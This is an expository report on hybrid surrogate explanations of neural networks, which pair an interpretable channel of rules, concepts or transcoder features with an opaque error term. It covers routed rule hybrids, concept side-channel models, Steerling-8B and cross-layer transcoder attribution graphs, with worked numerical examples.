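# Hybrid surrogate explanations: explaining a neural network through an interpretable channel and an opaque one

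## What a hybrid surrogate is

A hybrid surrogate is a stand-in for all or part of a neural network, and its output combines two channels. The interpretable channel consists of units meant for people to read, such as if-then rules, labelled concepts or the sparse features that researchers extract from language models. The opaque channel supplies whatever the interpretable channel misses, and nobody has a readable account of it. Different fields call it the error term, side channel, residual or black box. The interpretable share, or mixing ratio, is any number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the interpretable channel contributes.

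A neural network computes its outputs from learned numbers, many billions of them in a large language model, and the numbers come without explanations. One way to explain the network is to build a second, readable model that behaves like it. But a model small enough to read usually matches a large network badly, so a hybrid surrogate adds an unreadable part to make up the difference.

### Surrogates and fidelity

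A plain surrogate is a readable model that imitates a less readable one. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the task as a search through some class of readable models for the model g that minimises

L(g, f) + λR(g)

Here f is the original model, L(g, f) measures how far g and f disagree, R(g) grows with the complexity of g, and λ sets the weight given to complexity. In a small example from *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, the user trains a neural network, replaces the true labels in the data with the network's predictions, and fits a decision tree of at most three levels to the relabeled data. Such a tree has at most eight leaves, so a person can read all of it.

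Fidelity is the closeness of the match between the surrogate's outputs or activations and those of the original. For a network that gives a probability for a yes-or-no answer, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measures disagreement as an average squared gap:

D = E[(g(X) − f(X))²]

X is an input drawn from a stated distribution, and E is the average over that distribution. If two inputs are equally likely, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 while the surrogate gives 0.7 and 0.2, the squared gaps are 0.04 and 0, so D is 0.02. A lower D means higher fidelity. D depends on which inputs are averaged, since a surrogate can match the network well on common inputs and badly on rare ones. It doesn't depend on true outcomes, so a surrogate that reproduces the network's outputs exactly, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity.

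Readable surrogates vary a good deal in how closely they match the network they imitate. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which surrogates that match better often become more complex and harder to read. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) examined LIME-type surrogates, which imitate a network only near one input. The fidelity of linear models and ordinary decision trees fell steeply as the network grew more complex. Small networks are easier to match. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates for 32 clinical models by querying them. The match was worst for neural networks, but their average R² was still 0.941, where 1 is a perfect match.

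The gap can be wide for language models. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced one of the two main components of each layer in an 18-layer model with readable units. Their largest replacement gave the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a similar replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts for the single task it studied. An opaque channel is therefore most needed when the network is large and the inputs are varied.

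### The parts of a network

An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that a network computes on a particular input. A layer is one stage of that computation. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), the feed-forward part of the layer, transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write in simplified form as

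new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

The word "residual" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. In statistics, a residual is the part of a quantity that a model fails to account for, and in some hybrid models the word refers to the opaque channel. A transformer's residual stream, by contrast, carries its working state from layer to layer. "Error term" is a safer name for the part left unexplained.

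A network's neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that a dictionary method treats as single units, ideally with one meaning each. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an SAE expresses the activation for the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" as a mixture of three features, one each for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports. Training penalises both the squared error of the reconstruction and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty keeps the number of active features small but makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

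Unlike an SAE, a transcoder takes the input of a component, usually an MLP, and predicts the component's output through a sparse set of features, so it can replace the component. Concept bottleneck models use concepts labelled by humans. They first predict these concepts, such as the wing colour and beak shape of a bird in a photograph, and then predict the answer from the concepts alone. Barez and colleagues note that accuracy suffers when the concept list is not expressive enough. Newer variants also pass unlabelled information to the final prediction, which makes them hybrids.

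### The additive form

In the additive form both channels contribute to the same activation. If h is the activation that the original network computes, then

h = ĥ + e, with ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The vectors d are feature directions, the numbers a measure how active each feature is, and ĥ is the readable reconstruction. The error term e is what remains after subtracting ĥ from the original activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this form for SAEs. It inserts the reconstruction into the running model and adds the error back, so the residual stream keeps its original value. A researcher can then change one feature while holding the other features and the error fixed.

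Take an activation with three numbers, h = (6, 3, 2). Let the first feature have the direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 3, and let the second have the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation 5. The reconstruction is

ĥ = 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (6, 4, 0)

and the error term is e = (0, −1, 2). One common way to state the interpretable share compares squared lengths. The squared length of h is 36 + 9 + 4 = 49 and that of e is 1 + 4 = 5, which gives a share of 1 − 5/49, or about 0.90. Yet if the next step of the network happened to use only the third number, its whole input would come from the error term.

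The sum equals h for any dictionary. If a useless dictionary gives ĥ = (0, 0, 0), then e = h and the match is still exact. The match is exact because e is computed by subtraction, so only a run without the error term tests the features. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes the two cases for language models. A full replacement model replaces all MLP outputs with reconstructions, while a local replacement model corrects those reconstructions by adding the reconstruction error. The correction is often large, and *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that large error terms make it harder to trace computations from feature to feature.

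Fidelity can also be measured at two levels, by how closely the surrogate matches a layer's output and by how closely it matches the whole model's predictions. A surrogate that does better on one measure can do worse on the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and trained a simple linear correction on top. On Gemma 3 4B, this replacement reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but it came closer to the original model's next-token probabilities. Some of what the transcoders reconstructed evidently had little effect on the model's predictions.

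### The routed form

In the routed form each input goes to one channel or the other:

s(x) = r(x) if x lies in Ω, and b(x) otherwise

Here r is the readable model, b is the black box, and Ω is the region of inputs that the readable model handles. In *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), for example, an input that satisfies any rule in a positive set gets a positive label. An input that satisfies none of those rules but satisfies one in a negative set gets a negative label, and the black box handles the rest. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023), Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji define the transparency of such a system as the probability that an input falls in Ω. This probability is the interpretable share of the routed form.

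Suppose a bank uses a neural network for loan decisions and puts a short set of rules in front of it. Out of ten applications, the rules decide seven and the network decides three, so the rules' share is 0.7. The rules give the same answer as the network would on six of their seven applications. The other three match automatically because the network decides them, so the hybrid's fidelity is 9 out of 10. If the bank deletes the rule that caused the mismatch, the two applications it covered go to the network, so the share drops to 0.5 and fidelity rises to 1.

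At extreme settings, a hybrid reduces to just one of its two channels. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) trains rules under an objective that weighs accuracy, simplicity and transparency. A large enough weight on transparency sends every input to the rules, and a large enough weight on simplicity removes the rules and leaves only the black box.

Strictly speaking, the bank's system is a surrogate only because the network came first. Ferry and colleagues also describe the reverse order, in which builders fit the rules and then train a black box for the remaining inputs. This system has no original to match, so its builders judge it by its accuracy on real outcomes. The same is true of many concept models with side channels, which use both channels on every input. This report includes both kinds of system because they too divide the work between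 an interpretable channel and an opaque one, and they raise the same difficulty about what the division means.

### Plain surrogates and readable models

A plain surrogate's explanation leaves out its mismatch with the network. The three-level tree fully explains its own decisions, but wherever they differ from the network's, that explanation is wrong about the network. Vidal and Ferry cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who objects that approximate surrogates add another layer of opacity and possible error. A hybrid includes the mismatch as a visible component that a researcher can measure and study, but that component is opaque, so the hybrid's explanation is incomplete.

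Some models have exact plain surrogates. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that turns a tree ensemble (a collection of decision trees that predict jointly) into the smallest single tree with identical predictions. Even that tree may be too large to read. Finding it is also NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases.

A fully readable model, such as a scoring system or a short rule list learned directly from data, needs no surrogate. It is its own explanation, so fidelity is not in question. Rudin recommends such models whenever possible, especially for high-stakes decisions. Hybrids are of interest when a readable model would lose too much accuracy, or when the network is already in use and people want to know how it works.

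### Uses and open questions

The two forms serve rather different users. Routed hybrids come from research on decisions in areas such as healthcare, justice and finance. Ferry and colleagues argue that these hybrids let the user control how many decisions come from rules a person can check, and that the rules may improve accuracy because a simple model is less likely to overfit the easy cases. They add that routed hybrids remain under-used.

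Additive hybrids are mainly a research tool for language models. Researchers use them to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on a given prompt. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen refer to ten such investigations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, on topics including multi-step reasoning and planning, and to later software that applies the method to open models. Barez and colleagues still find few applications of cross-layer transcoders, which underlie those graphs, and suspect this is partly because they are hard to train at scale.

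Whether any of these uses is sound depends on three questions, one of which is what the interpretable share measures. The 0.90 in the additive example is a proportion of squared length and the 0.7 in the routed example is a proportion of cases, so the two numbers are not comparable. The share can be arbitrary even within one form. Ferry and colleagues show four hybrids that give identical outputs on every input but assign different regions to the interpretable part.

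Another question is whether a surrogate that matches the original also works in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues warn that their error-corrected models, which match the original exactly on a given prompt, may still use different mechanisms. They propose comparing how the surrogate and the original respond to the same internal change, and call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studied open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and found that neither similar predictions nor similar mechanisms ensured that the two models' outputs had similar attributions.

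Even a surrogate that closely matches the network, in outputs or in mechanism, may not help anyone understand it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which people could mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting components. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections after pruning.

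## Dividing the work by case or within each prediction

A routed hybrid gives a complete explanation for some decisions and none for the rest. An additive hybrid gives a partial explanation for every decision, because the opaque channel contributes to every output. Some designs combine the two.

### Rules that take some of the cases

*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* includes a small routed hybrid learned from heart-disease records. For each patient it works through three steps in order:

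1. Predict heart disease if the patient is under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178, or if serum cholesterol is at least 234, the code for a test called "thal" is not 3, and the vessel count is at least 1.
2. Otherwise, predict no heart disease if the chest pain is not of type 4 and the patient is over 40.
3. Otherwise, use the black box's prediction.

For example, a patient might be 52 years old, with a cholesterol level of 250, a thal code of 7, a vessel count of 1 and chest pain of type 2. The patient's age fails the first half of step 1, but all three conditions in the second half hold, so the hybrid predicts heart disease without running the black box. The patient also meets the conditions of step 2, but the hybrid applies the positive rules first. If the vessel count were 0, step 1 would fail and step 2 would give the opposite prediction. If the vessel count were 0 and the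 chest pain were of type 4, neither step would apply, so the black box would decide and a person reading the rules would know only that none of them applied.

The training procedure looks for the rules that minimise

Λ = error + θ₁ × complexity − θ₂ × coverage

Error is the fraction of training cases that the whole hybrid gets wrong. Complexity is the number of rules, and coverage is the fraction of cases that the rules decide. *Hybrid Predictive Model* keeps this objective but counts conditions instead of rules, so the heart-disease example has a complexity of 7 instead of 3. Without such a penalty, the search would favour long rules that are very accurate on a few training cases but unreliable on new ones.

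The two weights θ₁ and θ₂ set an exchange rate between accuracy and coverage. Under the version that counts rules, adding a rule lowers Λ whenever

increase in error + θ₁ < θ₂ × increase in coverage

Suppose θ₁ is 0.01 and θ₂ is 0.1, and a new rule would take over 20% of the cases. The coverage term improves by 0.02 and the penalty for the extra rule is 0.01, so the rule is worth adding if it raises the error by less than 0.01. That limit is one extra mistake per hundred cases overall, or one per twenty cases the rule takes over. If θ₂ is 0, a rule is worth adding only if it corrects enough of the black box's mistakes to offset its penalty.

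The error term compares the hybrid's predictions with the true outcomes, and the black box's predictions matter only where no rule applies. A rule that corrects an error by the black box therefore improves the objective, even though it makes the hybrid less faithful to the black box. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency* claims 100% fidelity for the cases that the rules cover, but this means that the rules exactly describe the hybrid's decisions. They don't show how the original network would have handled those cases.

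In the experiments in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, the share of cases that rules could decide without any loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. It was about 90% for credit-card defaults, whichever of three black boxes the rules were paired with, and between 10% and 26% for hospital readmissions of diabetes patients. None of these hybrids needed more than five rules.

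One hybrid, built from a survey of young people's exposure to violence, had a single rule. It gave a negative prediction to anyone who did not answer yes to any of three questions about violence or crime among family and friends. The rule decided 78% of cases, and the hybrid was as accurate as the black box alone. But the black box still made every positive prediction. If those are the predictions people will ask about, the 78% coverage overstates how useful the rule is as an explanation.

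Having the rules decide more cases can make a hybrid much less accurate. In an application to medical crowdfunding, a neural network was 96% accurate at predicting which appeals would fail, while a hybrid whose seven rules decided 82% of cases was 77% accurate. The network used a week of daily data on each appeal, but the rules could use only what was known at launch.

*Hybrid Predictive Model* also replaces the rules with a weighted sum of the input features, w·x, and two thresholds:

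- predict positive if w·x ≥ θ₊
- predict negative if w·x ≤ θ₋
- use the black box if w·x lies between them

Here the same score determines which model handles a case and what the interpretable model predicts. Training penalises the gap θ₊ − θ₋, which is easier to optimise than coverage. But even when the gap is narrow, many cases can still go to the black box if most scores fall inside it.

### Controlling the split

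Both rule-based methods start from the black box alone and repeatedly add or remove a rule, each time choosing at random whether to aim for a simpler model, wider coverage or fewer errors. They sometimes accept a change that makes the model worse, but less often as the search goes on. Ferry and colleagues found that this randomness makes it hard to reach a chosen level of coverage consistently.

Their alternative, HybridCORELS, extends CORELS, an algorithm that finds an optimal rule list (an ordered chain of if and else-if rules). HybridCORELS lets the user set the coverage directly. It also certifies that its readable part is optimal for the stated objective on the training data, though this doesn't guarantee that the rules are right in any broader sense. One version trains the black box first, and another trains the rules first. The rules-first version reweights the training examples so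 that the black box specialises in the cases left to it.

Ferry and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a hybrid could beat its own black box. They picture a square region divided into 36 small squares, each given one of two labels, so there are 2³⁶ possible models. If a simpler model labels the middle 16 squares in four blocks of four, the hybrid has only 20 small squares and 4 blocks to label, which leaves 2²⁴ possibilities. If the true pattern has a single label within each block, this smaller set still contains the right answer and offers far fewer ways to fit the training data by accident.

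From this idea, Ferry and colleagues derive an upper bound on the chance of a large error. The bound is tightest at an intermediate level of coverage. That level falls as the black box becomes more complex and rises as the training set grows. Because the bound is loose and assumes that some hybrid makes no errors, they advise against reading practical values from it. In their experiments, HybridCORELS matched and sometimes beat a standalone black box while using rules to decide some of the cases.

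### A readable sum and a black-box correction

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, divide each prediction instead of dividing the cases. Their model has the form

f(x) = π₁(x₁) + π₂(x₂) + … + κ(x)

plus a constant. Each π depends on one feature only, so a person can plot it as a curve. The last term, κ, is a black box that sees all the features at once and is there to capture their interactions. In an example with invented figures, the model predicts that a person earns $150,000. A doctorate contributes $40,000, a computer science degree $80,000 and a job in California $20,000. The black box adds the remaining $10,000, for reasons that don't separate into features.

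Training fits both parts together by minimising

average loss + λ₁J₁(π) + λ₂J₂(κ)

The loss measures the gap between the predictions and the true outcomes. J₁ pushes the contributions of unimportant features to exactly zero, which keeps the readable part short. J₂ penalizes the black box, a collection of small decision trees whose outputs are added together. Each leaf of each tree adds 1 + w² to this penalty, where w is the amount the leaf adds to the prediction, so the penalty grows with both the number and the size of the corrections. Training alternates between the two parts, improving the curves while the trees stay fixed and then extending the trees. The model would lose the black box if λ₂ were infinite and the readable part if λ₁ were.

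The formula alone doesn't determine how the two parts share a prediction. Suppose someone lowers the contribution of a doctorate by $5,000 and changes κ so that it adds $5,000 for everyone who has one. All the predictions stay the same, but the readable part now accounts for less of them. The penalty on κ discourages this, and Wang and colleagues choose its weight by cross-validation, which tests how well the model predicts data held back from training. The division a user sees is therefore partly a by-product of tuning for accuracy. In routed hybrids, the boundary between rules and black box can similarly be drawn in different places.

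### Concepts with a side channel

The readable units in PIE are columns of a table, such as education or place of work. A photograph has no such columns, so a concept bottleneck model uses predicted concepts as its readable units. A side channel carries other information from the photograph to the final prediction without going through the concepts.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that existing designs of this kind are special cases of one formula:

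p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(z|x) p(y|c,z)

The sum runs over all values of c and z. Here x is the input, c the concepts, z the content of the side channel and y the answer. One part of the model uses the input to predict the concepts, another uses it to predict the side channel, and a third predicts the answer from the concepts and the side channel. If the model uses a single value for each concept and for the side channel, the sum has only one term, p(y|ĉ,ẑ), where ĉ and ẑ are those values.

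Three designs show how much the parts can vary:

| Design | Side channel | How it predicts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Residual Model | A list of numbers with no assigned meaning | A neural network takes the concepts and the list together |
| Concept Memory Reasoner | A choice of one rule from a learned set | The chosen rule is applied to the concepts |
| Hybrid post-hoc concept bottleneck | A single number | A readable predictor, such as a linear layer, scores the concepts, and the model adds the number to that score |

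The hybrid post-hoc bottleneck resembles PIE in that it adds an opaque correction to a readable score to get its answer. The Concept Residual Model mixes the two channels inside a neural network, so their contributions can't be separated as terms of a simple sum.

The Concept Memory Reasoner resembles a routed hybrid turned around. In the heart-disease example, readable rules determine whether the black box acts. Here an opaque network determines which readable rule acts. Suppose the model has two rules for recognising a cat, one requiring whiskers and a tail and the other requiring only whiskers. For a certain photograph it gives whiskers a probability of 0.9 and a tail 0.8, and it selects the stricter rule with probability 0.7 and the looser one with probability 0.3. Treating the two concepts as independent, the probability of "cat" is

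0.7 × (0.9 × 0.8) + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.774

A person can read both rules and check the arithmetic, but cannot tell why the network selected the stricter rule. In an extreme case, the rules could explain nothing. If one learned rule always predicted yes and another always predicted no, the opaque choice between them would determine every prediction.

### Readable inputs and readable functions

Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A prediction has representation interpretability if it depends only on human-readable units, which in these models are the concepts. A model has functional interpretability if a person can follow how it gets from the concepts and side channel to the answer. Linear layers, logic rules and small decision trees usually qualify, though this depends on the user.

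A model with a single side-channel neuron can have either property without the other. Suppose the neuron already holds the correct answer, and a linear layer gives it a weight of 1 and every concept a weight of 0. The final step is easy to follow, but it only copies a number whose origin is opaque. Suppose instead the neuron always holds the same value, and a neural network predicts the answer from the concepts. The prediction then depends only on the concepts, but nobody can follow how the network combines them.

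Something close to the first situation occurs in practice. Debot and Marra trained a model with a linear final layer to predict whether faces in celebrity photographs were young. Many of its largest weights fell on side-channel neurons, so a reader could see that neuron 11 mattered a great deal but not what it stood for. When they trained the model with a penalty on its dependence on the side channel, the large weights moved to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy was 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without the penalty.

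On this task, most of the reliance on the side channel was evidently avoidable. It isn't always, even when the concepts contain all the information that the task requires. Debot and Marra's example uses the logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present and 0 otherwise. A linear predictor computes

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b

and answers 1 if the score is above zero. To be right in all four cases it would have to satisfy four conditions:

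- neither concept present: b ≤ 0
- only the first present: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second present: w₂ + b > 0
- both present: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b. Since b is not positive, −b is at least zero, so the last condition can't hold and no choice of weights works.

Two side-channel neurons solve the problem. One is active when only the first concept is present, and the other when only the second is:

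| c₁ | c₂ | z₁ | z₂ | z₁ + z₂ − 0.5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The neurons add no information about the input, because the two concepts determine both values. They supply a combination of concepts that the linear layer can't compute. Heavy use of a side channel may therefore mean that the concept list is incomplete, or only that the readable predictor is too simple. A neural network in place of the linear layer could compute XOR from the concepts alone, but nobody could follow that final step. So for a fixed level of accuracy, a more readable function can require less readable inputs.

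Debot and Marra observed this trade-off on a task where a model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits from their images, and where the concepts are sufficient for the prediction. Models with simple readable predictors were either accurate and wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. The Concept Memory Reasoner could in principle avoid this trade-off, since its rules can express more than a linear layer can. In practice it did so only after Debot and Marra changed how it learned its rules, and it then scored nearly perfectly on both accuracy and independence from the side channel.

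Models with neural-network predictors did not need the side channel for this task, but they still relied on it when trained only for accuracy. With the penalty, they stopped relying on it and remained accurate. The ordinary training objective does not favour the interpretable channel when both channels lead to the right answer.

### A split inside a language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build a similar division into a language model from the start of training. Their model, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters. All its predictions pass through the split, which is the model's own final stage. Steerling-8B is not a surrogate for another model.

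At each position in the text, the model's transformer layers produce a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. Where an ordinary language model passes h straight to the output layer that computes the logits, Steerling-8B first rewrites it as a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, is a weighted sum of 33,732 directions, one for each labelled concept. The unlabelled part, û, is a weighted sum of 101,196 other directions, whose meanings come from training. The error term, ε, is the remainder, h − k̂ − û. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest labelled concepts and the 128 strongest unlabelled ones are active at a time.

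To create the labels, a language model first tagged 44 million short passages. The team clustered and filtered the roughly 500 million resulting tags into a final list of concepts. These range from broad themes to narrow technical topics, and some describe tone or purpose. A second model then learned to assign the concepts to the rest of the training text.

Because the output layer is linear, each logit splits in the same way as the hidden state. Take a hidden state of just three numbers, h = (6, 3, 2), with

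k̂ = (4, 1, 0), û = (1, 2, 1), ε = (1, 0, 1)

If the output layer scores a word with the weights (1, 0, 2), the labelled concepts contribute 4 to the word's logit, the unlabelled concepts 3, and the error term 3. These add up to 10, the same logit that the weights give when applied directly to h. The labelled concepts' 4 can be divided further into a contribution from each concept.

In Debot and Marra's terms, the final step is a readable function, but only some of its inputs are readable. The unlabelled concepts don't fit fully in either channel, because a researcher can inspect each one separately but nobody assigned it a meaning in advance. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless count them as readable in concept contribution, their main measure of the readable channel's share. The transformer layers that compute h are also opaque, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model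 is understandable.

Training minimises the sum of four losses, all with equal weight in the main training run:

L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

L_LM is the language-modelling loss. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden words, and L_LM measures how well it fills them in using h̄.

L_concept compares the predicted concepts with the labels. The labels apply to whole passages, so a label for "cooking" says that the topic occurs in the passage but not at which word. The model therefore combines its predictions for the hidden words into the probability that the concept appears at least once. If three hidden words have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the combined probability is

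1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.64

and the loss compares 0.64 with the label.

L_rec trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce the part of h that the labelled ones miss. It subtracts the contribution of the correct labels from h and penalises the squared distance between the remainder and û. If the model predicted the labels perfectly and û equalled this remainder, the error term would be zero. A small error term therefore doesn't show that the labelled concepts account for much of h, because the unlabelled ones may account for most of it.

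L_indep discourages the unlabelled concepts from duplicating the labelled ones by penalising linear correlation between û and k̂. This loss and L_rec adjust only the part of the model that predicts the unlabelled concepts.

Two further measures push the model to use its concepts. Training sometimes replaces the predicted labelled concepts with the correct ones, partly to limit leakage, where a labelled concept carries extra information. Training also sets some of the error term's values to zero at random, a technique called dropout. The dropout rate was 0.1 in the main training run and 0.3 in a later stage on data richer in mathematics and code.

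Dropout matters because the error term otherwise cancels any shortcoming in the concepts. Substituting its definition into the sum gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

When the finished model generates text, there is no dropout and the error term stays in place, so the output layer receives exactly the hidden state that the transformer layers produced. As in the additive form generally, this match and the exact split of each logit come from subtraction and would be exact for any concepts, however poor.

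Madsen and colleagues tested the effect of removing the error term by training two smaller models, one with the term and one without, with about 1.5 billion parameters in their transformer layers. The model without it had to express everything through concepts, labelled or not, so its concept contribution was 100% by construction. Its language-modelling loss was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with the error term. Guide Labs kept the term in Steerling-8B, which scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size on standard benchmarks. Those models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power in training.

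## Replacement models for language models and their error terms

Guide Labs built the split into Steerling-8B before training it. For an existing language model, researchers have to add the split afterwards. A leading method is circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues trained interpretable replacements for the MLPs of two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model, and used them to trace how each model produced particular outputs.

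### The cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP, and its features contribute only to that MLP's output. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) imitates all of a model's MLPs. Each CLT feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

The encoder turns the stream at layer ℓ, written x_ℓ, into feature activations:

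a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

Each row of the matrix E_ℓ is the direction that one feature responds to. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder then estimates the MLP output at layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = D(1→ℓ) a₁ + D(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the squared distance between the estimates and the true MLP outputs y_ℓ, added up over layers:

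L_MSE = Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

The second keeps the number of active features small:

L_sparsity = λ Σ tanh(c · ‖D_i‖ · a_i)

The sum runs over all features i in all layers. ‖D_i‖ is the length of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, however strong its activation is. Without ‖D_i‖ in the formula, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

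A toy network with two layers, one token and no attention shows how the parts fit together. Let the token's embedding, the vector that first enters the stream, be (1, 0), and let the true MLP outputs be y₁ = (2, 1) and y₂ = (5, 6). Feature A, in layer 1, responds to the direction (2, 0), so its activation is 2. It writes along (1, 0) in layer 1 and along (0, 1) in layer 2, which gives

ŷ₁ = 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0)

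The stream entering the second MLP is (1, 0) + (2, 1) = (3, 1). Feature B, in layer 2, responds to (1, 1), so its activation is 4. It also writes along (1, 1), and therefore

ŷ₂ = 2 × (0, 1) + 4 × (1, 1) = (4, 6)

The estimates miss the true outputs by (0, 1) and (1, 0), so L_MSE is 2.

### Running the model on features alone

The replacement model replaces the MLP outputs with the estimates ŷ and computes everything else, including attention, as usual. In the toy network, the stream after layer 1 becomes (3, 0) instead of (3, 1), so feature B's activation falls from 4 to 3. The final stream is (6, 5) instead of (8, 7). If the first number is the logit of some word, the replacement model gives that word a logit of 6 instead of 8. The error in layer 2 causes half of this shortfall. The error in layer 1 causes the other half indirectly, by weakening feature B, which contributes to the logit.

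Errors also compound in this way in real models. Ameisen and colleagues point out a further difficulty. They trained the CLT on streams from the original model, but in the replacement model it receives streams that its own earlier errors have altered.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
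| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The 11.5% reconstruction error is an average over layers, measured while the CLT receives the original model's residual stream. Without corrections, the same CLT matched the original model's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts.

Those prompts came from the Pile, a public collection of text, with the books removed. Ameisen and colleagues set the confidence limit to leave out "boring" tokens, so the match would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still give about 50% as the figure for full replacement. That figure is for the 18-layer model, and Haiku's CLT, which has almost twice the reconstruction error, might not do as well.

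### Correcting the model for one prompt

Since the uncorrected replacement differs so often from the original, Ameisen and colleagues study a local replacement model, which they build anew for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators.
2. Replace each MLP with the CLT's estimate plus an error term, e = y − ŷ, for that layer and token position.
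3. Hold the recorded attention patterns and denominators constant.

An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much information an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, brings in from each position in the text. Normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size. The weights and the divisor both depend nonlinearly on the stream. Once they are constants, everything between one feature and the next is linear, so the contributions to a feature's input add up.

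In the toy network, the error terms (0, 1) and (1, 0) restore feature B's activation to 4 and the final stream to (8, 7). All activations and logits now match those of the original network. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to it.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the token embeddings, the error terms and the logits of likely outputs. The weight of an edge from feature s to a later node t is

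A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activation adds to the input of t. To find w, the method follows each decoder vector that s writes before t along every linear path to t, and measures how far the result points in the direction that t responds to. Some paths run straight along the residual stream, and others pass through attention heads, where the method multiplies the vector by the head's frozen attention weight and by a fixed matrix. The method excludes paths through other features because those features have their own edges.

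In the toy network the edges are:

| From | Into feature B | Into the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1 | 1 |
| Feature A | 2 | 2 |
| Feature B | – | 4 |
| Error term, layer 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Error term, layer 2 | – | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 8 |

Each total equals the node's actual input. A quarter of feature B's input comes from an error term, so even a path made of readable features is only partly explained.

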